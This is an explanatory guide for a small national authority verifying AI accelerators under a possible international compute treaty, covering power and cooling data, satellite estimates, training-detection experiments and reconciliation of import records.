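# Technical skills a small national authority needs to verify AI compute

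## What a national authority would have to check

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. Accelerators are chips, such as data-center GPUs, built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Several research groups have proposed that states agree to limit such training, or at least report it, and let others check. Much of the detail in these proposals concerns the United States and China, but many other countries also have accelerators. Each would need a national authority, an office able to say what is in the country's data centers and back that up. The authority would carry out the country's treaty duties at home and deal with both domestic firms and an inspectorate, the international body that would check states' declarations and visit sites.

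The model for a national authority comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which obliges every member state to designate or set up a national authority as its point of contact with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The authority collects reports from companies that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities, uses them to prepare the state's declarations, and escorts OPCW inspectors on their visits. It needs domestic law to do this, since the treaty binds states rather than companies; the United States passed its implementing act in 1998. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the OPCW's enforcement staff at about 100 international civil servants, which would hardly be enough if national authorities did not do the paperwork first.

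### Why chips are easier to check than software

Chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be freely copied or stored on a disk, and most of the case for checking computing follows from this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five properties: advanced AI requires computing, large installations are physically conspicuous, a state can withhold hardware, officials can measure it in agreed units, and few companies make it or own much of it.

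A few firms dominate the top of the AI chip supply chain. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. For a country with no chip industry, this means that practically every accelerator on its soil came from abroad. Further down the chain, a few major distributors sell to a diffuse network of small resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A reseller's invoice may well be the only one that customs officers in a small country ever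 see.

Electricity use is the other sign of a data center. Ten thousand H100s (the NVIDIA accelerator that the field uses as its standard for comparison) draw about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a large steady load suggests a data center but doesn't prove there is one.

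Two things weaken the case. First, Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that takes 9,000 accelerators today would take 1,000 in two years, and a building with 1,000 accelerators has much the same rooftop cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Second, establishing what machines computed is far harder than counting them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data-center computations as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. However, that rating is for one wary state trying to satisfy another, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Verification should be easier for a government questioning a company under its own law.

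### What exists and what is only proposed

Export controls and energy reporting already produce records that a national authority could use, though both were designed for other purposes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses shipments of advanced accelerators, holds filings that name quantities and end users, and can inspect. Those filings record what exporters have shipped over time, so they don't show what hardware is now in a given building. Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs; only data centers with a special approved status must keep them, and report twice a year. A US rule of November 2026 also deals with remote access to computing. Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year.

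No AI treaty with declarations and inspections exists. The closest official activity is talks between the US and China. Their May 2026 summit produced a planned dialogue on AI, which China announced as a formal outcome. The US had not issued a similar statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, which would not require anyone to count chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the talks and that China had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

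The written proposals go much further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the two powers strike a deal in 2029 and later pause frontier development. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They discuss mechanisms that vary in maturity, and they want more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty text is the most detailed of these proposals, say the political will for it is missing.

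### What a host state would owe

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into common categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Five include reporting on how the computing is used. Five would monitor electricity consumption, which Koopmanschap and Barten classify as a way to find hidden sites rather than to check declared ones.

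The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues indicates how much work those categories could involve. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, the state would submit a register of these clusters listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working and stay on the register until the international body had certified their destruction. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, where they could measure power, heat and network traffic, and operators would declare what they run.

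The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The state would also have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it began, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement, in which developers notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power checks that notice before granting access.

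Inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, classes it as currently deployable and names labor as the limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore start with records. An inspectorate would monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. It would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites only when something looked odd or a state asked for an inspection. National authorities would presumably have to supply much of the data.

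An honest state would also have a selfish reason to do these checks well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a host government may reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory sooner than an international body would, and that a failure to report one could indicate complicity. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government had missed a violation or hidden it.

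### Four questions

For any one site, these duties come down to four questions:

1. How much equipment is running?
2. Does it match what entered the country?
3. Who uses it?
4. What did they use it for?

In a similar breakdown, Baker and colleagues say a verifier must establish that declared work happened as described, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared machines do nothing else on a large scale, and that no large undeclared machines exist. They add that a cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest check. That is a reason for an office with little staff time to do all four checks passably before doing any one of them well.

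A US criminal case from 2026 shows the danger of relying on a single check. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace servers that had already left. An inspector with only a list of serial numbers might well accept the replicas as real, but one who also read the electricity meter would have reason to be suspicious, because dummy servers draw no power.

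The third question seems to have had the least attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make computing providers verify who their customers are.

### How small is small

A "small" authority here means a handful of officials in a country with perhaps one or two large AI data centers. They have no national laboratory to take hardware apart and little or no satellite intelligence. Existing agencies operate on a much larger scale. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap, though BIS also polices a great deal besides chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Hiring more people also looks difficult for a small authority, because inspectors'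 pay is far below what AI companies offer.

A small national authority needs satellites less than one might expect. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the image classifier behind this figure missed all four smaller sites in its sample. A government can examine declared sites without satellites by requiring companies to report, requesting consumption records from the utility and import entries from customs, and interviewing the technicians who built them. Like larger states, it will struggle to prove that nobody is running a few hundred accelerators in an ordinary-looking warehouse.

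### The example facility

Suppose the operator of a hypothetical data center in such a country declares 1,000 servers. Each server is a box with eight H100-class accelerators, plus the ordinary processors, memory and network cards that supply them with work. The operator also declares one training run, with its dates and total FLOP.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Servers | 1,000 |
| Accelerators, eight per server | 8,000 |
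| Peak arithmetic rate, 16-bit numbers | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | about 126.6 million |
| Training runs | 1 |

The first two rows and the last come from the declaration. The other two follow from the chip's specifications, which an official can look up. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is that rate in trillions multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. An authority can add TPP across chips, which lets it compare sites that hold different chip models. The total for 8,000 H100s is 126,592,000.

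The IT load is the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and losses in power delivery. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total facility energy divided by the energy that the IT equipment uses. A site that takes in 13 megawatt-hours while its IT equipment uses 10 has a PUE of 1.3. The utility bill shows all 13 megawatt-hours, but the accelerators use only part of the 10 that reach the IT equipment.

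A tenant is a customer that uses computing equipment someone else owns or operates. The company that signs the declaration may know little about the work its tenants run on its machines.

Utilization, finally, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If utilization is 40 percent here, the facility performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent in their own calculation and call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40 percent, the facility would pass the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in under an hour and the prohibited 10²⁴ in less than four days. Two of the other proposals set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same 8,000 accelerators would need about ten years to reach and could not realistically reach before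 they wore out. A small authority therefore cannot know how closely it must watch them until negotiators choose the threshold.

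## Reading a data center's power and cooling data

How much equipment is running is probably the easiest of the four questions to answer, because the electricity utility already keeps the main record. It meters the whole site for billing and usually has no stake in what the operator declares about AI. An official who can estimate the number of servers from that reading can check the operator's declaration independently. The estimate is rough, and for a site with 1,000 servers it can easily be off by a couple of hundred.

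### From the grid connection to the chip

A site the size of the example facility would normally take its electricity at medium voltage (thousands or tens of thousands of volts). Transformers in a substation step the voltage down, and switchgear splits the supply between the cooling plant and the computer halls. Power for the halls passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries run the servers during an outage until the backup generators have started. It then goes to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and to the power supplies inside each server, which feed the chips. Each stage produces its own records. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain and models it to scale up measurements on single servers to whole sites.

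| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Kind of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Connection agreement | Utility | Contracted |
| Main meter | Billing data, often one average per 15 or 30 minutes | Utility and operator | Actual, whole site |
| Substation | Transformer nameplates, electrical drawings | Operator, sometimes the planning office | Installed |
| Backup generators | Air-quality permit | Environmental regulator | Installed |
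| UPS | Log of output power | Operator | Actual, close to the IT load |
| Rack | Metered power strips | Operator or tenant | Actual, per rack |
| Server and chip | Built-in sensors | Whoever runs the software | Actual, per machine |

Contracted load is the most that the utility has agreed to deliver. Installed load is what the equipment could carry, and actual load is what the site draws at a given time. Only actual load is evidence of running servers, but permits and press releases tend to give the contracted and installed figures. The paperwork for the example facility might show a 20-megawatt connection, two 20-megawatt transformers and 18 megawatts of generators, even though the site draws 14.3 megawatts. The operator may have contracted for growth. The second transformer may be a backup for the first, in which case adding up the nameplate ratings would count the same load twice.

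Backup generators are a somewhat better guide to peak load, since operators often size them to carry the whole site. However, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers, warns in its *Methodology* that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, increasingly so at the largest sites.

Staff also need to check the units. Utilities often write connection agreements in megavolt-amperes, which measure total power, including the part that does no useful work. If the ratio of useful to total power (the power factor) is 0.95, a 15 megavolt-ampere connection can deliver only 14.25 megawatts.

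A more serious gap is that the utility's meter doesn't record power the operator generates on site. Some AI data centers start up on their own gas turbines before the grid connection is ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. If a site has turbines, the official also needs the readings from their output meters and the gas bill.

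### Where operators measure PUE

PUE converts the utility's whole-site reading into the IT load:

**IT load = facility power ÷ PUE**

Vercellino and colleagues note that the IT load can be as much as 90 percent of a site's total, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.11. Many sites are less efficient. Epoch AI cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research body, that found an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 megawatts or more. It also cites an average of 1.09 for Google's own sites in 2025.

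Part of the variation comes from where operators put the IT meter. They can measure IT power at the output of the UPS, at the distribution units that feed rows of racks, or at the servers' own plugs. Some power turns to heat in the wiring between these points, so a meter further upstream counts those losses as IT load and gives a lower PUE. Suppose the example facility loses 3 percent between the UPS and the servers. With 14.3 megawatts entering the site and 11 reaching the servers, a meter at the plugs gives a PUE of 1.30 and a meter at the UPS gives 1.26. An official who mistook the second figure for a measurement at the plugs would overestimate the site's size by about 32 servers. A PUE is therefore of little use to an authority unless the operator also reports where the meter is.

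Officials should also match the PUE to the period of the meter reading, using a July PUE for a July reading. Companies usually publish an annual average, but chillers work harder on a hot afternoon than on a winter night. Epoch AI uses a separate "peak PUE", the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity, which it expects to be slightly higher than the average. By default it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. PUE also tends to rise when the servers are less busy, because some pumps, lights and transformers draw nearly the same power regardless.

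Officials can't directly compare figures from air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites. An air-cooled server has its fans inside it, so their power counts as IT load. Liquid cooling replaces most of those fans with pumps outside the server, whose power normally counts as overhead. If fans used 1 of the example facility's 11 megawatts and the operator removed them without changing anything else, the site's draw would fall from 14.3 to 13.3 megawatts, but its PUE would rise from 1.30 to 1.33. In practice, PUE usually falls with liquid cooling, because it can work with warmer water and so needs less refrigeration, which cuts the overhead as well.

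Reading this data will matter more as hardware changes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a current NVIDIA rack with 72 accelerators draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center, and is hard to cool with air alone.

An authority can read the IT load directly if it has access to the UPS log or the rack meters. If it has only the utility bill, it needs PUE to convert the facility's total consumption to IT load.

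### How many servers a meter reading allows

With the IT load in hand, the number of servers follows from a second formula:

**servers = (IT load − network and storage) ÷ power per server**

Vercellino and colleagues report that the manufacturer rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. The accelerators account for 5.6 kilowatts, at 700 watts each, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. One thousand servers at their full rating draw 10.2 megawatts. Adding an allowance of 0.8 megawatts for network and storage equipment gives an IT load of 11 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.3, the main meter would read 14.3 megawatts.

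Working back from facility power to IT load is less precise. An official who knows only that the facility draws 14.3 megawatts and that its PUE is between 1.2 and 1.4 gets an IT load between 10.2 and 11.9 megawatts. The 1.7-megawatt gap is enough to power about 167 servers, or more than 1,300 accelerators.

The rating introduces an even larger error. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements on servers of this type by Latif and colleagues, who trained an image classifier and a language model and recorded a peak of 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below the rating. If the example facility's servers behaved like that, the honest site would draw about 12 megawatts with every machine busy. A reading of 14.3 megawatts would then mean that there are too many servers:

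| Assumed PUE | Servers at 10.2 kW each | Servers at 8.4 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,090 | 1,323 |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 1,214 |
| 1.4 | 923 | 1,121 |

All six numbers are consistent with the same meter reading, so 14.3 megawatts is best treated as a ceiling. A reading well above it contradicts the declaration, because 1,000 servers running at their full rating could not use that much. But a reading at or below it proves little, since an operator with 1,200 servers drawing 8.4 kilowatts each would also pass.

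The allowance for network and storage equipment is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get the IT load, based on expert advice and the reference design for a newer NVIDIA system. At that ratio, an IT load of 11 megawatts would include 1.4 megawatts for network and storage equipment and support only 946 servers running at their rated power.

Idle machines add little to a site's power readings. On the H100 computers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, Vercellino and colleagues measured an average of 72.5 watts for an idle accelerator and 696 watts under a stress test. An operator could keep hundreds of servers idle during the week of a visit to lower the reading by several megawatts. Officials should therefore ask for at least a year of readings and look at the highest load the site sustained. Machines that are switched off don't appear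 in the readings, so only a physical count with serial-number checks will find them.

The best way to narrow the range is to measure a server's power use directly instead of relying on its rating. An official could ask the operator to run a standard stress test on one rack, and then an ordinary job, while the official watches the rack's meter. An hour of this would give the power per server under that building's cooling and settings. The official would need to pick the rack, but the test would be a small burden on the operator.

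### Checking the heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling water provides another measurement of the same load:

**heat removed = water flow × specific heat × temperature rise**

The specific heat of water is about 4.186 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through the halls, each kilogram carries away 41.86 kilojoules. Removing 11 megawatts, or 11,000 kilojoules a second, therefore takes about 263 kilograms (11,000 ÷ 41.86), or about 263 liters, of water a second.

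The building's control system normally logs the flow and the two temperatures. Since the operator runs that system, an inspector may prefer to strap an ultrasonic flow meter and a pair of thermometers to the outside of the pipe. If one thermometer reads half a degree high and the other half a degree low, a true rise of 10 degrees is measured as 9 or 11, and the calculated heat is off by 10 percent, or 1.1 megawatts, enough to power more than 100 servers. Antifreeze lowers the water's specific heat, by several percent in a strong mixture, so the inspector should ask what is in the loop.

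The reading also depends on which pipe the inspector measures. Epoch AI notes that a site's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total power, because power supplies and lights also give off heat. A loop that serves the whole building should therefore show a little more than 11 megawatts. Water on the far side of the chillers also carries heat from the compressors. Many AI halls use both liquid and air cooling, so a meter on the liquid loop alone may miss a large part of the load.

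This check is hard to do at a site that blows outside air straight through the halls. Removing 11 megawatts of heat with a 10-degree rise in air temperature takes roughly 900 cubic meters of air a second, spread over many fans, whereas cooling water runs through a few pipes.

If the site has evaporative cooling towers, the water company's bill provides a rough cross-check that the operator doesn't control. The 263 liters recirculate, but evaporation removes some water permanently. If evaporation removed all 11 megawatts of heat, the towers would lose about 4.5 liters a second, or nearly 400 cubic meters a day. They would need a bit more than that in fresh water because they also flush some out. These figures are all too imprecise to overrule a good electricity meter, but they are useful because an operator who falsifies the power data would have to falsify the heat and water data to match.

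### What the EU's reporting scheme collects

A European authority could start with data that operators already report. Under the EU's energy reporting rules for data centers, operators submit four types of data each year, which the industry association EUDCA lists as general information on the site, energy and sustainability indicators, indicators on the computing equipment, and data traffic. Officials use these data to calculate four sustainability indicators, including PUE. According to the Green Web Foundation, the data go first to a national regulator and then to the European Commission. The Commission's public dashboard shows only aggregates, but a national authority could ask the regulator for facility-level figures if domestic law lets the two share them.

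Coverage is the main problem. About 770 facilities, roughly 36 percent of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. No member state supplied full information. Ireland is a relevant case because it is a small country with a large data-center industry. Its government had trouble setting up the systems to collect the data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*.

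The quality of the data is also doubtful. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) could compare average PUE by country and size only for sites that had reported both total and IT energy. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that disputes over confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting.

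Even a complete return may omit older servers, because operators must report on computing equipment only if they installed it after the rules took effect in June 2024. The annual energy total also doesn't show when the site used the energy. The example facility would use about 125,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load. A return of 62,500 could mean that half the servers were busy all year or that all of them were busy for six months, and the authority would want to know about a six-month training run. The authority can best use the scheme as a list of sites and a first check on PUE. For finer detail, it should ask the utility for interval data.

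### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Satellite images help when an operator hasn't reported, or when officials doubt what it reported. The images show equipment outside the building, so officials can use them to estimate installed capacity but not actual load.

Epoch AI's method begins with the cooling units. An analyst identifies their type, counts them, counts and measures the fans, and looks up the likely capacity of one unit in a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

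**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

Adjusting cooling capacity for overhead excludes heat that doesn't come from IT equipment, which leaves an estimate of IT power. Multiplying that by peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives total facility power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

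Most estimates match less closely than Omaha's. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the model's figure, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of other reference values, such as estimates from known numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For the example facility, that range is 7.9 to 15.4 megawatts, or roughly 690 to 1,430 servers at the manufacturer's rating. A satellite estimate could therefore show that a declaration of 300 servers was false, but not whether a declaration of 1,100 was accurate.

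The most worrying error is mistaking one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can still house tens of thousands of accelerators.

Several independent sources can make up for much of this. For the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, including the substations, cooling units and gas turbines. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

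Someone without specialist training can learn to recognize a data center's main power and cooling features in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that backup generators appear as rows of thin rectangles without fans, that cooling towers have large round fan openings, and that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Seeing these features requires images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, which even a poor authority can afford for a handful of sites.

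However, the guidance comes mostly from American sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Smaller sites often occupy ordinary buildings, and the example facility, at 14 megawatts, would be one of the difficult ones. Epoch AI's own database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (plausible range 30 to 79 percent). It tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, so an authority can't treat a site's absence from the database as evidence that no data center is there.

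### What the load curve suggests

Plotted over time, power readings give hints about what the equipment is doing, as well as how much of it is running. Training uses thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days or months, and at hourly resolution it looks like a steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centers' strain on power networks. The load from inference, which means serving a model to users, rises and falls with demand, with some random variation. If a daily rise and fall gives way to six weeks of flat load, an official could reasonably ask the operator whether the site has switched from inference to training.

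Sharp dips in power are another clue. The same review describes training loads that fall within seconds from near full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent of it, then recover just as fast. At the example facility, the IT load would drop from 11 megawatts to between 2.2 and 2.8 megawatts. A billing meter that records half-hour averages would hardly show a 30-second dip, which would lower the average by only about 1.3 percent.

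Exceptions are common in both directions. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers and saw the power swing between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as the job switched between training and testing the quality of its images. They also expect inference in large batches, with no user waiting, to run close to the chips' rated power, as training does. Officials also can't work out the expected curve for a serving site from ratings or averages. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which simulated power traces from measurements on real servers, found that these figures miss the peaks and ramps. A load curve alone can give officials a reason to ask questions, but it is far from enough evidence for an accusation.

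### Experiments on telling training from other work

A finer measurement might work better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would likely be difficult to classify what chips were doing from power consumption and similar external signs if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. They suggested that physical inspection could often replace such techniques. Three experiments from 2026 are more encouraging, though each has a limitation for a small authority.

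The cheapest method uses sensors already in the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine NVIDIA chip models, and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It distinguished training from the other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the non-training runs. At that rate, a single check of 1,000 servers that were only serving users would flag about 30.

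Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 types of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip's clock. When they tested the classifier on a type it had not been trained on, detection fell below 90 percent for five of the 20. A larger problem is that the operator controls the software that sends the counters to the official, and could replay old readings. The method already works for a cloud company watching its tenants, but an authority would need chips with tamper-proof reporting to use it on the cloud company itself.

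In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on the operator's software by clamping a current probe to the power cable of a single H200, a chip similar to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most recognizable sign of training was the drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model.

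Three of the four disguises the researchers tested failed at least 99 percent of the time against a classifier trained on the other disguises. The fourth, which adjusts a small part of the model and hides those updates among long stretches of inference, escaped detection more often until they added a rule that looks for the dip. All four slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But the test used one chip in a laboratory. The example facility has 8,000 chips, and an official can't put a probe on each one or leave a probe unattended without protection against tampering.

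For a small authority, the most practical place for a meter is where power enters the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what a single meter there could detect in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, all the accelerators calculate together and then exchange results together, so the power rises and falls about once a second. The frequency drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a technique from sonar that cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the frequencies in each, and searches for a peak that persists from piece to piece while moving slowly. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows.

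A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would trigger about three alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent for the whole day. They then tried eight disguises to evade the test, most of which did little. The one that worked made the amount of work vary wildly from step to step. In its best form, it hid 73 percent of the windows without slowing the machines, but the running test still flagged 87 percent of such runs within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a trial with a very small model, reaching the same result took 93 percent more computing.

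A basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. The utility's 15-minute data are therefore too coarse to use, and the authority would have to install its own meter.

The results are promising, but I would not base a law on them yet, because the simulated site is based on published descriptions of data-center power and nobody has tested the method on a real data center.

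Several loads other than training have a similar rhythm in their power use, including batch inference, some non-AI programs and the chips' own power controllers. Batteries could also hide this rhythm from the meter by charging and discharging in time with the training steps, and an operator may have installed them legitimately to protect the grid. If a site has batteries, the authority would need a second meter between them and the servers.

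The operator of the example facility has declared a training run, so an official would expect to find signs of training. The official would check whether the days on which the rhythm appears match the days in the declaration, and ask about any that don't.

A power meter is a poor measure of how much computation took place. Wasil and colleagues expected that officials could convert a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations, though perhaps only accurately enough to catch large violations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on A100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator, and found that power draw only weakly limits hidden work. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so an operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved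 for something else. In the worst case, the energy reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. The bound fell to about 6 percent when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. Energy data can therefore help officials check a declared training run, but only once they know a good deal about the run.

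## Reconciling accelerator counts with import records

A meter reading can leave the size of the example facility uncertain by a couple of hundred servers. Trade records can be much more exact, because an import form was filled in for nearly every crate of accelerators that entered the country. The authority has to reconcile these records with the accelerator counts, which means matching two independent records of the same items and explaining every difference. Someone with customs or accounting experience can do most of this at a desk. The main difficulty is that governments designed import forms to collect duty and trade statistics, so the forms record the cost of goods better than they identify them.

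### The ledger

The arithmetic is what a shopkeeper would use to check a stockroom:

**opening stock + imports − exports − retirements = what should be on the floor**

Opening stock is the number of servers already in the country when the ledger begins. It is often the weakest figure, because nobody was keeping a ledger before. NVIDIA began shipping H100-class chips only in late 2022, so an official who can get import records back to that year can start the count for those chips from zero. Imports are servers that arrived to stay, and exports are servers that left, with or without a permit. Retirements are servers whose destruction can be proved, so a broken server in storage stays in the count.

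This version works for a whole country. For a single building, the official also has to add servers that arrived from other domestic sites and subtract those sent to them.

Servers and accelerators need separate columns, because a technician can pull eight accelerators out of a server and ship them in a much smaller box. Each chip model also needs its own ledger, because sixty servers with an old chip and sixty with a new one give the same box count, but their TPP may differ several-fold.

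The two sets of records being compared must also come from parties with different interests. An operator's asset register will nearly always match its declaration because the operator wrote both, so a match proves very little. A list of serial numbers obtained directly from the manufacturer is far better evidence.

### What each document can prove

| Document | Who produces it | What it shows | What it often lacks |
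|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entry | Importer or its broker | Tariff code, value, weight, origin, importer | Chip model, serial numbers |
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Model, quantity, price, buyer | Final location |
| Packing list | Shipper | Contents and weight of each crate | Price, sometimes serial numbers |
| Permit | Licensing office | Permitted item, quantity and end user | Whether the goods moved |
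| Serial list | Manufacturer or seller | Each server, sometimes each accelerator | Later swaps and repairs |
| Asset register | Operator | Location, dates of purchase and disposal | Equipment that tenants own |

The customs entry is the natural starting point, because customs officers already hold it and can penalize an importer for a false one. The entry alone rarely identifies an AI server, so the official uses it to find the invoice, which normally gives a model number, and then the packing list, which shows which crates contain that model.

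Weight is a useful check on all three. NVIDIA's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or 170 with its packaging, so a consignment of 100 should weigh about 17 metric tons. The airline weighs the freight itself and records the result on the air waybill. If the packing list shows 100 servers and the waybill shows 12 tons, someone has made a mistake or removed equipment.

A permit to export 50 servers allows the holder to ship any number up to 50, including none, so the ledger should use the quantity that customs officers saw leave. The permit only establishes that the departure was legal.

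The operator keeps an asset register mainly for accounting, to write off the cost of equipment over its working life. The register usually gives each machine's purchase date and location, but covers only what the operator owns. Servers that a tenant has installed in the building will be on the tenant's register, which may be kept in another country.

### Why honest records disagree

Customs officers classify goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes to which each country can add its own digits. None of the six-digit codes is specific to AI servers. A server with eight H100s would usually be classified under 8471.50, which covers data-processing units, including ordinary servers. A separate accelerator card may come under 8473.30, for computer parts, and a bare chip under 8542.31, for processors of all kinds. An official who searches import records for 8471.50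 will therefore find ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and will miss some accelerators imported as cards or chips.

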